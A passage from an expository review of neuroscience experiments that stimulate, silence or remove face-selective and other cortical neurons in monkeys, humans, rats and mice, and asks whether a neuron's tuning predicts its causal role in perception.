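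The effect depended on the electrode's position to within millimetres in the one monkey tested for this, so the current hadn't simply disrupted the whole region. The layout of the first tasks may be part of the explanation. Animals, faces and houses all had the upper target and objects had the lower one, so a tendency to choose the upper target would have affected all three tasks. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the preference of the stimulated neurons is only one of several factors that determine the effect.

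Differences in method may explain why this result seems to contradict the face experiment. Kumar and colleagues used three times the current that Afraz and colleagues did, for three times as long. Afraz and colleagues also never asked their monkeys to sort houses from other objects, so they couldn't have noticed a similarly broad effect.

### What patients report

The fusiform face area is a face-selective region of the human fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe. It has a posterior part and a middle part, about a centimetre apart. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes there to find the source of a patient's epileptic seizures, and researchers can use the same electrodes to stimulate the cortex.

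Josef Parvizi and colleagues reported in 2012 that they had passed current between two face-selective electrodes while a patient looked at people in the room. "You just turned into somebody else," he told the examiner. "Your face metamorphosed." He later explained that the face had become distorted rather than turning into another intact face. He saw such changes in the seven trials with current through these electrodes, but not in four sham trials or in three trials with nearby electrodes that weren't face-selective. A television and a balloon seemed to change only slightly, though the researchers tested each just once. About 500,000 neurons lay under each electrode, so the experiment tested a region, not single face cells.

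In *Facephenes and rainbows* (2017), Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues stimulated the fusiform face area of another patient while he looked at various objects. Whatever the object, he saw a fleeting face, which the researchers called a "facephene". Discover Magazine's *Facephenes* quotes him on looking at a ball: "I see an eye, an eye and a mouth, sideways." When he looked at an experimenter, the face seemed to turn into an anime character. When the researchers stimulated nearby colour-selective sites, he saw rainbows instead.

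The patient said that the objects themselves, such as the box and ball, didn't change apart from the added faces and rainbows. His reports fit the idea that later stages treat activity in a face-selective area as a face. Schalk and colleagues go further and conclude that some regions are causally engaged in only one mental process, which is a lot to infer from stimulating one patient. An area that produces the sight of a face when stimulated might still contribute slightly to seeing boxes, and only silencing it could reveal that.

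Neither of these cases shows how often stimulating a face-selective site produces such effects. Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues recorded from eight patients and stimulated 52 fusiform sites while the patients looked at a face (*Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing in the human temporal cortex*, 2020). The table gives the number of sites where stimulation made the face look distorted.

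| | Posterior fusiform | Middle fusiform |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective sites | 6 of 17 | 0 of 7 |
| Other sites | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

Overall, stimulation distorted faces at 25% of the face-selective sites and 11% of the others. A difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in six, so these numbers alone are weak evidence that selectivity predicts the effect. The three non-selective sites where stimulation distorted faces make the evidence look somewhat stronger. All three were right next to face-selective sites, and two weakly preferred faces themselves, so Schrouff and colleagues think the current probably spread to face-selective tissue. Face selectivity may therefore be necessary for a distortion, but it isn't sufficient, because stimulating three-quarters of the selective sites had no effect.

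Location predicted the effect better, since all nine effective sites were in the posterior part. Stimulating a posterior site made one patient say that one eye "became someone else's", but stimulating two face-selective sites in the middle part, only a centimetre away, had no such effect. Location and selectivity are hard to separate, though, because the posterior face-selective sites also tended to be more selective. Schrouff and colleagues tested few middle sites and call this part of their work anecdotal, because they had to do it at the bedside without the controls of a laboratory task.

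Chong and colleagues reported in 2013 that stimulating the fusiform face area in a single patient interfered with the patient's ability to tell faces from scenes, and that the interference was greater where the neurons were more face-selective.

The two hemispheres also differ. *Electrical stimulation of the left and right human fusiform gyrus causes different effects in conscious face perception* (2014) reported face-selective sites on both sides, but only stimulation on the right changed how faces looked. On the left, stimulating strongly face-selective sites produced effects unrelated to faces, such as flashes of light. Schrouff and colleagues saw the same pattern, with one exception in a left-handed patient. Evidently, sites on the two sides can be equally selective for faces but differ in their influence on what a person sees.

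*Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas* reports that patients almost always detected stimulation of early visual areas but rarely detected stimulation of the fusiform face area. When they did see something, they saw a simple shape or colour and never a face.

Even when stimulation changes face perception, the stimulated site may not be solely responsible. In one patient, current at any of four face-selective sites reduced face-selective activity in distant regions, including some in the other hemisphere, according to *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation within the Human Cortical Face Network*. A face could therefore look distorted because stimulation disturbed much of the network.

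### Perceptography

Monkeys can't describe what stimulation makes them see, but Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, found a way to obtain a picture of it. They used an array of small lights on the surface of the central IT cortex to activate neurons optogenetically in two monkeys. Each light activated about a cubic millimetre of cortex.

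The monkeys' only task was to report whether stimulation had occurred. They looked at a computer-generated image for a second. Halfway through, the image changed at random for 150 milliseconds, and on half the trials a light stimulated the cortex at the same time. When Shahbazi and colleagues first introduced the image changes, the monkeys often mistook them for stimulation, and their false alarm rate rose from 8% to 39% in one and from 5% to 38% in the other. This confusion suggests that stimulation had a visual effect. Within a day, both monkeys had learned to tell the image changes from stimulation.

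The researchers then searched for image changes that the monkeys could not tell apart from stimulation. One program generated hundreds of altered versions of an image, and another picked out those that caused false alarms without making the monkeys miss more real stimulation. The first program then produced new variants of the selected images, and the cycle repeated, typically for five rounds. The researchers called the final image a "perceptogram". On average, the monkeys reported stimulation on 70% of the trials that showed a perceptogram with the stimulating light off, even though they received no reward when they were wrong. For images outside this selection process, the rate was 3% to 6%.

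Each perceptogram took 30,000 to 50,000 trials, but the method seems reliable. When Shahbazi and colleagues repeated the whole process for the same image and site, it converged on a similar picture. Brighter light also made the perceptograms differ more from the original image.

The perceptograms from one site had little in common. According to object-recognition software, the objects that stimulation added to different starting images overlapped no more within a site than between sites. This counts against a "labelled line", in which activating a neuron makes the animal see the neuron's preferred stimulus, whatever is in front of its eyes. Shahbazi and colleagues compare the neurons to the eye's colour receptors. One type responds most to green light, but activating it doesn't necessarily make a person see green, because the colour seen also depends on the other receptors.

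The monkeys were also worst at detecting stimulation when the screen was blank. If people are similar, what patients are looking at could help explain why some notice stimulation of the fusiform face area and others don't.

The 2024 experiment could not directly compare selectivity with the effect of stimulation because the light arrays didn't record neural activity. The stimulated neurons may have had mixed preferences, in which case there was no single preferred object to look for. In the conference abstract *Perceptography of face neurons*, Shahbazi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem with electrodes that could both record and stimulate, placing one array in a face patch and another in central IT cortex.

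Stimulating the face patch produced perceptograms with faces, even when the starting image was an object, while stimulating outside the patch did not add faces to objects. These results are close to what Schalk and colleagues' patient described. They suggest that a labelled line may be a fair approximation where many neighbouring neurons share a preference, even if it fails elsewhere in IT cortex.

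The added faces appeared only on the side of the image opposite the stimulated hemisphere, which is also where real faces made the neurons in the patch respond most strongly. The neurons' selectivity therefore predicted both what the monkeys would see and roughly where. The abstract doesn't give the number of sites or the false-alarm rates, which are needed to judge how consistent the effect is.

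## Silencing face-selective cortex and its surroundings

Electrically stimulating a face patch can apparently make a monkey see a face where there is none, but that doesn't show that the monkey normally relies on the patch. To test whether it does, researchers have silenced face patches with light or muscimol, and have surgically removed much larger parts of IT cortex. The deficits range from two percentage points to a severe and lasting impairment, and larger removals haven't always caused larger deficits.

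### Telling male faces from female ones

In *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015) trained two monkeys to report whether a face was male or female. A neuron can be face-selective without helping with this task. If it responded equally to every face and to nothing else, it would detect faces perfectly but carry no information about gender.

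A computer-generated face appeared for 100 milliseconds to the left or right of where the monkey was looking, and the monkey answered with an eye movement. The researchers set the difficulty so that the monkeys were right 85–95% of the time. On a random half of the trials, they used optogenetics to suppress neurons in a region about a millimetre across, in or near the middle face patch.

At 17 face-selective sites, the light lowered accuracy by 2.02 percentage points when the face appeared on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere. It had no significant effect when the face appeared on the same side, which is evidence against a general loss of attention. At 23 sites that were less face-selective, the light suppressed firing about as strongly but had no significant effect on accuracy.

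Muscimol, which silenced a region about three millimetres wide, had a larger effect. After six injections into the face-selective cluster, accuracy was 5.53 points lower for faces on the side opposite the injection than for faces on the same side. Six injections at least two millimetres away from the face-selective tissue had no detectable effect.

### Why a drop of two points is informative

A monkey that guesses is right half the time, so one that is right 90% of the time can lose at most 40 percentage points. The light also left most of the relevant neurons working. At the median site it removed a third of the spikes that an image evoked, and it reached only part of a cluster about three by four millimetres in one hemisphere. Afraz and colleagues note that even removing or cooling much larger parts of IT cortex typically lowers performance by about 10–15%.

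The monkeys completed about 1,600 trials per session, or roughly 400 for each combination of side and light. At 90% accuracy, chance alone would typically make accuracy with and without light differ by about 2 percentage points in one session, as much as the effect itself. Over 17 sessions, the typical chance difference falls to about half a point, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the effect. Because trials with and without light were mixed at random, tiredness or changes in motivation should have affected both about equally.

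The drop therefore shows that the monkeys were using the silenced neurons, but it doesn't show how badly they would do without any face patches. The drop also tended to be larger at more face-selective sites, with a moderate correlation (0.46). A line fitted to all 40 sessions gives a loss of 0.27 points at sites with no face selectivity and 3.1 points at the most selective sites, where d′ was about 3.6.

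### Finding faces among other objects

In *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald (2017) tested face detection, a skill closer to what face cells seem suited for. Two monkeys had three seconds to find and touch a target among 24 objects on a touchscreen. The target was a human face, a monkey's body or a shoe, and a coloured disc showed the monkey which to look for. The objects were partly transparent, at one of ten levels of visibility, over a cluttered texture. The researchers called these artificial collages natural scenes.

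Researchers injected muscimol into monkeys' middle lateral face patch (ML), together with a tracer visible on a brain scan. On average, the injection covered 44% of the patch, and 76% of the injected volume lay inside it. Across 11 sessions, silencing ML reduced performance at finding faces by about 11%. The visibility at which the monkeys found half the faces rose from 0.37 to 0.45. Even at a high visibility of 0.85, they did only as well as they normally would at 0.49.

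Silencing ML did not significantly impair the search for bodies or shoes, even when Sadagopan and colleagues combined the two categories to make a small effect easier to detect. Ten injections outside ML had no significant effect on finding faces. Performance on bodies and shoes did fall slightly, so the effect of silencing ML may not be perfectly specific to faces. Some of the drug may have leaked into a neighbouring body patch.

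Researchers disagree about whether face cells help monkeys see other objects. These results count against a large role in recognising objects generally, but bodies and shoes are a poor test of the claim that the cells help with round objects such as apples and clocks.

The experiment probably underestimated the importance of ML for faces. The researchers silenced only one of the brain's twelve temporal face patches, and the monkeys could move their eyes to bring a face into the half of the visual field that the intact hemisphere handles. The deficit also shrank by about 1% with each session, perhaps because the monkeys learned to move their eyes this way or to use other features.

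In *Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces*, Azadi, Lopez and colleagues (2024) injected muscimol into the middle face patch of two monkeys that were free to look around pictures for ten seconds at a time. The monkeys still found the faces as quickly as before and looked at them for as long, which at first seems to contradict the earlier experiment.

The difference probably comes from the task. The 2024 experiment used ordinary images of faces, objects and scenes, which did not require searching through faint, overlapping shapes. In pilot tests by Sadagopan and colleagues, monkeys with nothing silenced quickly found even the faintest faces when no cluttered texture was behind them. When the search is easy, the other patches may carry enough information to find a face without ML.

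The injections did change where on a face the monkeys looked. One monkey looked 1.4 seconds longer, and the other 1.0 seconds longer, at the eye nearer the injected side. When a monkey looks at one eye of a face, the rest of the face lies to one side of its gaze, and mainly the opposite hemisphere responds to it. Azadi and colleagues suggest that activity in face cells normally draws the gaze towards that side, and that silencing the cells stops this. However, an injection outside the face patch had a similar but weaker effect in one monkey (0.4 seconds), and half the dose had no significant effect anywhere.

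### Preference for a category and information for a task

Silencing face-selective sites impaired judgements of gender, possibly because it disrupted the detection of faces. Doris Tsao and Margaret Livingstone had proposed in 2008 that face processing has two stages, in which face cells first detect that a face is present and this allows later stages to tell faces apart. On this account, silencing face cells would impair judgements of gender even if the cells carried no information about gender. Alternatively, the monkey may read gender directly from neurons that respond differently to male and female faces, whether or not those neurons prefer faces to other objects.

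Afraz and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by grouping their sites into 16 small regions. They measured gender information by how well a weighted sum of the local neurons' activity could classify a face as male or female. The loss of accuracy correlated with both gender information (0.60) and face selectivity (0.57). With only 16 regions, that difference is too small to favor either explanation, particularly because regions with more gender information also tended to be more face-selective (a correlation of 0.58). Afraz and colleagues prefer the direct explanation because it could apply to any object task, but they acknowledge that their experiment can't exclude a gate.

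The distinction is easier to test where neurons have less obvious preferences. Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019), in *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT*, injected muscimol at 25 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys, choosing the sites without looking for any particular preference. An image of a bear, elephant, dog, chair or plane appeared for 100 milliseconds, in varying positions and from varying angles, and the monkey then chose between two objects. Each monkey performed six or ten of these comparisons, such as dog against bear, in random order, and none involved faces.

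At the 11 sites where they also had suitable recordings, the researchers compared two ways of predicting which comparisons would suffer. One used the strength of the neurons' responses, and the other used discriminability, which is how well the neurons' activity distinguishes the two objects. Suppose that a site has these average responses, and that its firing is equally variable for every object:

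| Object | Average response |
|---|---|
| Dog | 40 |
| Bear | 40 |
| Chair | 20 |
| Plane | 10 |

The site responds most strongly to animals, but it responds identically to a dog and a bear, so a monkey could not use it to tell them apart. If response strength determined causal importance, silencing the site should most impair the comparison of dog and bear. If discriminability determined it, silencing should leave that comparison intact and impair the comparison of chair and plane, because the site's responses to those two differ, even though both are weak.

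Every version of the discriminability prediction that Rajalingham and DiCarlo tried correlated significantly with the actual pattern of deficits, while the predictions from response strength did not. Discriminability measured at a distant site didn't predict the deficits either, so the deficits depended on the information in the local neurons. The discriminability predictions were still imperfect, perhaps partly because the researchers had recorded from only a few neurons around each site.

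Discriminability is a kind of selectivity, but it concerns the particular objects that the animal has to tell apart. A preference for animals over vehicles and furniture could therefore predict importance for sorting animals from other things but not for telling dogs from bears. In the face experiments, the two kinds of selectivity happened to occur in much the same places.

### How the deficits change from site to site

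The average effect in Rajalingham and DiCarlo's experiment was only about 2 percentage points, but silencing a site usually impaired some comparisons and spared others. To keep chance variation from exaggerating this contrast, the researchers identified the most and least affected comparisons from half the trials and measured the deficits in the other half. The monkeys' sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.44 for the most affected comparison and by 0.06 for the least affected, which was not significantly different from zero.

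The deficits were as uneven as in simulations where each injection affected about a quarter of the comparisons. Averaged across all sites, however, they were fairly even across comparisons. IT cortex seems to contribute to all these comparisons, with different parts contributing to different ones. An experimenter who tested one site on one comparison would therefore often find no deficit.

Injections at nearby sites caused similar patterns of deficit. For sites less than a millimetre apart, the patterns had a noise-corrected correlation of 0.92, and the similarity fell steadily with distance. An exponential curve with a full width of about 3.3 millimetres at half its height accounted for 36% of the variation in similarity among 62 pairs of sites.

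Some of this similarity was inevitable. Each injection silenced a region about 2.5 millimetres wide, so if the regions were spheres, two injections half a millimetre apart would share about 70% of their volume. Neighbouring IT neurons also have similar responses, and Rajalingham and DiCarlo think both factors contributed. The experiment therefore can't show how functions are divided within IT cortex at scales below a few millimetres.

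### Large lesions with mild effects

Older experiments often found that removing large areas of cortex did less harm than the measurable effect of silencing a few millimetres would suggest. The result hardest to reconcile with face cells being important for recognising faces comes from Heywood and Cowey, who in 1992 tested monkeys after removing the cortex of the superior temporal sulcus (STS), a long groove in the temporal lobe, on both sides of the brain. Much of the monkey's face-selective cortex lies there. According to *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, a commentary on later recordings from face cells, the lesions had only a small effect on recognising individual faces, and the effect wasn't specific to faces.

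The location of the lesions may be part of the explanation. Researchers had not yet mapped face patches with functional MRI, so they could not check which ones a lesion had removed. The commentary mentions another face-selective region, outside the sulcus and towards the front of the temporal lobe, that the lesions could have spared. But location is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Afraz and colleagues found their face-selective cluster in the lower bank of the same sulcus.

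The effect of a lesion also depends on the task. In *Sensitivity to eye gaze in prosopagnosic patients and monkeys*, Campbell, Heywood and colleagues (1990) trained monkeys to pick out the photograph in which a person was looking straight ahead. The monkeys learned this easily, but failed after the researchers removed the banks and floor of the STS. Similar lesions therefore severely impaired one judgement about faces and barely affected another. Monkeys may recognise a familiar photograph of a face by its outline or hair, which would not help them judge the direction of gaze.

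Difficulty alone doesn't determine which tasks are impaired by removing IT cortex. In *Inferior temporal lesions do not impair discrimination of rotated patterns in monkeys* (1978), monkeys without IT cortex learned to tell a pattern from a rotated copy of itself almost normally, but were severely impaired at learning other discriminations, including some that normal monkeys find no harder.

Practice can also hide a deficit. In *Perceptual processing in the ventral visual stream requires area TE*, Eldridge, Matsumoto and colleagues (2018) tested three monkeys several years after removing area TE, the front part of IT cortex, from both hemispheres. The monkeys sorted images that blended cats and dogs in different proportions. They learned the first set more slowly than normal monkeys but had caught up by the 14th repetition.

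Eldridge and colleagues suspected that these monkeys had memorised a telling detail, such as the tail. When they covered parts of the images with a checkerboard mask, performance fell much further in the monkeys without TE than in the others. The monkeys without TE were also clearly worse when every image was new, and they continued to make more mistakes on images near the boundary between cat and dog, however much they practised. Their contrast sensitivity was normal, so they could see the images well enough.

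In a later experiment with briefly shown images, *Dissociation between area TE and rhinal cortex in accuracy vs. speed* found that removing TE reduced the maximum slope of the monkeys' psychometric curve by about 30%. Removing the neighbouring rhinal cortex, which is important for memory, did not significantly affect accuracy.

Other cortex can also compensate for the loss of TE. *Contributions of the Monkey Inferior Temporal Areas TE and TEO* (Setogawa, Eldridge and colleagues, 2021) found that removing TEO, the part of IT cortex just behind TE, only mildly impaired image sorting. Removing TE alone also has a mild effect, but removing both areas caused a severe and long-lasting impairment. If TE received all its information through TEO, removing TEO alone should have been as damaging as removing both. The two areas instead seem to work partly in parallel, a view that *Enhanced neural plasticity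 in monkey TE compared to TEO during learning* also supports. A and B in the toy face detector compensated for each other in the same way.

Recovery could therefore explain much of the gap between the lesions and the injections, but off-target disruption may also contribute. Liu, Behrmann and colleagues (2022) found in *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit revealed by fMRI* that silencing ML alone in two monkeys reduced responses to faces in all three of the other face patches they examined in the same hemisphere. A monkey that fails to find faces after an injection into ML may therefore fail partly because activity is weaker elsewhere.

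The influence ran in both directions. Silencing two patches at the front of the temporal lobe made the middle patches less face-selective by reducing their responses to faces but not to objects, so their selectivity depends partly on feedback from the front. When Liu and colleagues silenced the middle patches, they found no significant change in nearby object-selective regions, which fits the face-specific deficit that Sadagopan and colleagues observed.

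### What silencing and stimulation can each reveal

Azadi and colleagues distinguish "causal production", where one event is enough to cause another, from "causal dependence", where the event may be only one of several contributing factors. Silencing tests for dependence, so it can show that a monkey uses ML to find a faint face in clutter, which stimulation could not show.

But as with the MT lesions, the deficit doesn't show what the silenced neurons were signalling. Stimulation is more informative about this because its effect has a direction.

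Electrical stimulation might settle whether face cells act as a gate for judgements of gender. If monkeys read gender directly from these cells, current should produce more "male" answers at sites that respond more to male faces and more "female" answers at sites that respond more to female faces. If the cells act as a gate instead, current would not push the answers in opposite directions at different sites. The test would work only if neighbouring neurons share a preference for male or female faces, as neighbouring MT neurons do for directions of motion.

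## Activating single neurons and chosen groups of neurons

Microstimulation excites many neurons at once, so it can test a column or a face patch but not a single neuron. For more precision, experimenters can place a fine glass pipette against one neuron and make it fire, or use a laser to activate a group of neurons they have picked one by one.

### Driving one neuron

Each of a rat's large whiskers has its own column of about 10,000 neurons in the barrel cortex, the part of touch cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. In 2008, Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht reported that making one of these neurons fire could change a rat's behaviour. They trained rats to respond whenever a weak current passed through the barrel cortex. They then tested the rats with bursts of about 14 spikes in a single neuron, mixed with catch trials without stimulation.

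Rats sometimes respond on catch trials, which have no stimulation, so the effect is the difference between the response rates with and without stimulation. *What do single neurons in the rat’s brain contribute to movement* (Brecht, 2006) presented early results in which rats responded on 25.8% of trials with single-neuron stimulation and 19.9% of trials without it. The effect reported in 2008 was similar, with stimulation producing a response on about 5% of trials, according to *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* (Knauer and Stüttgen, 2019). Current too weak to make the neuron fire had no effect, and neither did twice the usual current delivered outside the cell, so the rats were responding to the neuron's own spikes.

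Houweling and Brecht did not use tuning to choose which neurons to stimulate. The effects varied greatly from cell to cell, and in *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* (2009), Brecht describes them as weak on average but sometimes strong. Stimulating probable inhibitory neurons had stronger and more variable effects than stimulating probable excitatory ones.

Some of the variation between cells must be chance. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* (Bernardi, Doron and colleagues, 2021) describes one set of results from a later experiment, covering 119 excitatory neurons and 2,407 trials, or about 20 trials per neuron. If a rat responds 25% of the time, chance typically shifts a score based on 20 trials by about 10 percentage points, twice the average effect. Averages for a type of cell are therefore much more reliable than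 scores for single neurons.

In *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, Tanke, Borst and Houweling (2018) tested whether a neuron's responses to touch predict its causal importance. They gave rats a barely detectable whisker stimulus and also made a single neuron fire. For most excitatory neurons, activating the cell did not change how well the rats detected the stimulus. But a small subset of neurons in the deep layers responded strongly to whisker stimulation, and activating one of these had an unexpectedly large effect.

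This is some of the best evidence that a single neuron's responses predict its causal importance, although it comes from few neurons. It also concerns how strongly a neuron responds rather than how selective it is, and a neuron could respond strongly to every whisker. Driving single fast-spiking inhibitory neurons also improved detection, even though such neurons usually respond to a broad range of stimuli.

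The pattern of a neuron's spikes can matter more than their number. In *Spiking Irregularity and Frequency Modulate the Behavioral Report of Single-Neuron Stimulation* (2014), Doron, von Heimendahl and colleagues found that rats detected irregular firing in an excitatory neuron more often than regular firing. Lengthening a steady current from 100 to 400 milliseconds raised the average number of spikes from 6 to 23 but hardly changed detection.

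Bernardi and colleagues looked for a readout that would behave this way in a simulated network of 2,600 neurons. A readout that summed the network's activity detected longer stimulation much better than shorter stimulation, which the rats did not. A readout that responded to changes in activity matched the rats' results fairly well. If the brain works like this, a neuron's importance depends on how its firing changes over time as well as on its readout weight.

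A neuron's importance doesn't depend only on how many others share its job. Bernardi and colleagues report that single-neuron stimulation affected behaviour in the barrel cortex but not in the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex. The thalamus has only about 250 neurons per whisker, according to *Behavioral detectability of single-cell stimulation in the ventral posterior medial nucleus* (2008), so if numbers alone determined importance, one might expect each to matter about 40 times as much as a cortical neuron.

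### Choosing neurons and activating them with light

Two-photon holographic stimulation lets experimenters measure the tuning of many neurons and then activate the ones they want. A typical experiment has six steps:

1. The experimenters give neurons two genes. One makes a protein that glows more brightly when the neuron fires, and the other makes a light-sensitive channel that excites the neuron.
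2. They film the neurons through a microscope while the animal looks at stripes of different orientations, for example, and work out each neuron's tuning.
3. They test how each neuron responds to the laser and adjust the power, as in *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* (2024).
4. They choose a group, such as 30 neurons that prefer vertical stripes.
5. A liquid-crystal device shapes the laser beam into a hologram with a bright spot on each chosen neuron. In the most widely used version, which *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation and its potential application* (2026) describes, each spot then traces a spiral over the cell body.
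6. They film the neurons again to see which ones the light activated.

The channels open efficiently only where pairs of photons arrive almost simultaneously, which happens mainly at the laser's focus. In one barrel cortex experiment, the light's effect on a neuron fell by half when the spot was 5 micrometres to the side of it or 20 micrometres above or below it, so the light may also have activated some neurons just above or below the targets.

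This precision is essential in the visual cortex of mice. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2026) notes that neurons that prefer the same orientation are barely clustered there. An electrode would therefore excite neurons with many different preferences.

### How many neurons can a mouse detect?

Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, used holographic stimulation to find the smallest group of active neurons that a mouse could detect. They targeted neurons in the barrel cortex that had a light-sensitive channel, regardless of tuning. The mice first learned to lick for a reward when diffuse light activated the area, and then when a hologram targeted 200 or 100 neurons. In the final test, the hologram targeted between 5 and 200 neurons, and on average a little under half of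 the targeted neurons responded.

Dalgleish and colleagues fitted a curve to the mice's response rates. About 14 active neurons were enough to raise the rate a tenth of the way from its minimum to its maximum, about 22 raised it halfway, and 37 raised it nine-tenths of the way. An earlier estimate by Huber, Petreanu and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse optical microstimulation in barrel cortex drives learned behaviour*, was about 60 neurons, but they used diffuse light and could count the activated cells only afterwards, in brain tissue.

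Mice can just detect the activation of 14 neurons. At the end of training, the mice responded on 11% of catch trials and on 88% of trials with 200 targets. If the same range applied in the test, activating 14 neurons raised the response rate by about 8 percentage points, not much more than the 6 points that Brecht reported for one neuron in rats.

Dalgleish and colleagues suggest several reasons for this discrepancy. They stimulated excitatory neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, while the single-neuron studies mostly stimulated layer 5, which sends much of the cortex's output to other areas. The strongest single-neuron effects also came mainly from inhibitory cells. Differences in training, and between rats and mice, could also contribute.

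These results show that mice can detect activity in a small group of neurons regardless of the neurons' tuning, but not what the mice perceived, because any noticeable sensation would have been enough for a correct answer. A monkey that reports upward motion when current excites MT neurons tuned to upward motion tells us much more about what those neurons contribute.

Training may also have created the readout that the experiment measured, by teaching the mice to use a kind of activity that they would otherwise have ignored. From one session to the next, their detection rate for small groups of neurons rose from 17% to 28%, and the improvement was similar whether Dalgleish and colleagues activated the same neurons or different ones.

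Ni and Maunsell trained monkeys to detect electrical current in visual cortex, and the current the monkeys needed fell from about 50 to 5 microamps over a few thousand trials, according to *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks*. The monkeys also became worse at detecting real visual stimuli, but recovered with visual practice. Cicmil and Krug point out that without recordings of the neurons' tuning before and after training, researchers can't tell whether training changed the neurons themselves or later stages of processing.

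Computer models also suggest that training matters. In simulations from *Optimal detection of single-cell stimulation* (Bernardi and Lindner, 2017), a readout could detect one extra active neuron about as well as rats do if it gave slightly more weight to particular neurons, a bias meant to represent training. *Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex LII/III* (2024) raises the related concern that animals may detect artificial activity through pathways they don't normally use for sensing.

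Stimulating a single neuron can cause movement without such training. When Brecht stimulated single neurons in the motor cortex of lightly anaesthetised rats, the rats' whiskers made small, slow movements. Stimulating excitatory and inhibitory neurons moved the whiskers in opposite directions.

### Activating neurons with the same orientation preference

Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, chose which neurons to activate by their tuning. Their mice learned to tell two orientations of stripes apart. When the researchers activated groups of neurons that preferred one orientation or the other, the mice tended to respond as if they had seen the matching stripes.

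A general increase in activity wouldn't make the mice answer differently for the two kinds of group, so the neurons' tuning evidently determined which answer they gave. But comparing two tuned groups doesn't show how well activating an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would work. The neurons' layer also mattered, since smaller groups in layer 5 were as effective as larger groups in layers 2 and 3.

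The activated neurons may not have produced the behaviour alone. Once Marshel and colleagues activated enough similarly tuned neurons, many others with related preferences became active too. This recruitment was stronger after the mice had learned the task, but it didn't require learning. The light can therefore directly activate far fewer neurons than contribute to the behaviour.

Luis Carrillo-Reid and colleagues, also in 2019, compared activating chosen neurons with activating random ones. Their mice learned to lick for one orientation and not for another. The researchers built a statistical model of which neurons tended to fire together. They used it to find neurons that could reactivate the whole group associated with correct licking, an ability called pattern completion. *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior* (2022) contrasts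 this method with choosing neurons by their average activity during a task.

Activating the chosen neurons improved performance when the stripes were faint. Activating just two of them could make a mouse lick without any stripes if the rest of the group also became active. Activating random neurons during high-contrast stripes made performance worse.

Stimulus contrast may partly explain the difference. *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* (2024) reports an experiment in which 12 mice detected visual stimuli while researchers used light to activate groups of similarly tuned neurons. When the mice were more engaged, stimulation improved detection at 2% contrast but impaired it at 10%, where the stimuli were easier to see. The group that Carrillo-Reid and colleagues activated was also active when mice mistakenly licked for the wrong orientation, so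 its activity may have reflected the decision to lick more than the sight of particular stripes.

Researchers can check whether artificial activity resembles normal vision more easily in the brain than in behaviour. In the 2026 mesoscope experiment, they trained a decoder, a program that infers the stimulus from neural activity, on responses to stripes of four orientations. They then stimulated similarly tuned neurons with no stripes on the screen, and the decoder could classify the activity that followed. The stimulation had therefore produced activity somewhat like that of real vision, but this doesn't show whether the mice saw stripes.

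Similarly tuned neurons don't always reinforce each other. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025) found that activating a group of them could have opposite effects on the surrounding network, depending on the group's size. *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex* (2025) found that raising activity in some neurons tuned to a tone reduced the responses of others with the same tuning. Activating more similarly tuned neurons may therefore not produce a proportionally larger effect on behaviour.

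It is also unclear whether there is a critical number of neurons. In *Critical scaling of cortical ensembles without cooperative amplification*, Ribeiro, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) activated groups of 1 to 16 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice and found no threshold above which the groups recruited disproportionately many other neurons. Each additional spike in the activated neurons recruited less activity than the one before. Groups of up to 16 may have been too small to reach the critical number that Marshel and colleagues describe.

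### Place cells that mark a reward

The clearest comparison of tuned neurons with other neurons comes from the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory and navigation. Its place cells are active when an animal is in a particular location. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (Robinson, Descamps and colleagues, 2020), mice ran along a two-metre virtual track and had to lick in a reward zone to get sugar water. More than ten licks elsewhere ended the trial without a reward.

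The researchers first recorded each mouse's place cells for 15 minutes. They then activated one of three groups of neurons as the mouse passed the middle of the track, before it reached the reward zone. The groups were place cells for the reward zone, place cells for the start of the track, and neurons that were not place cells. When the researchers targeted place cells, an average of about 14 of the targeted cells responded per session.

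Activating the reward-zone cells made the mice lick more in the middle of the track. Activating start-zone cells or non-place neurons did not, even though more neurons responded in the sessions with non-place neurons. Across all sessions, the number of activated reward-zone cells predicted the change in licking, accounting for 34% of the variation, although this result was only just significant with 12 sessions. The total number of activated neurons did not predict the change.

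After Robinson and colleagues activated start-zone cells, mice spent more time beyond the reward zone, as expected if they had misjudged how far they had run. Activating reward-zone cells had the opposite effect. The start-zone result helps to answer the objection that reward-zone cells might signal an expected reward, or licking itself, instead of a location.

This experiment also avoids the problem of training, because Robinson and colleagues had not taught the mice to respond to stimulation, and the mice could lose the reward by licking too early. The light evoked less activity in the place cells than moving along the track did, so the effect did not depend on unnaturally strong firing.

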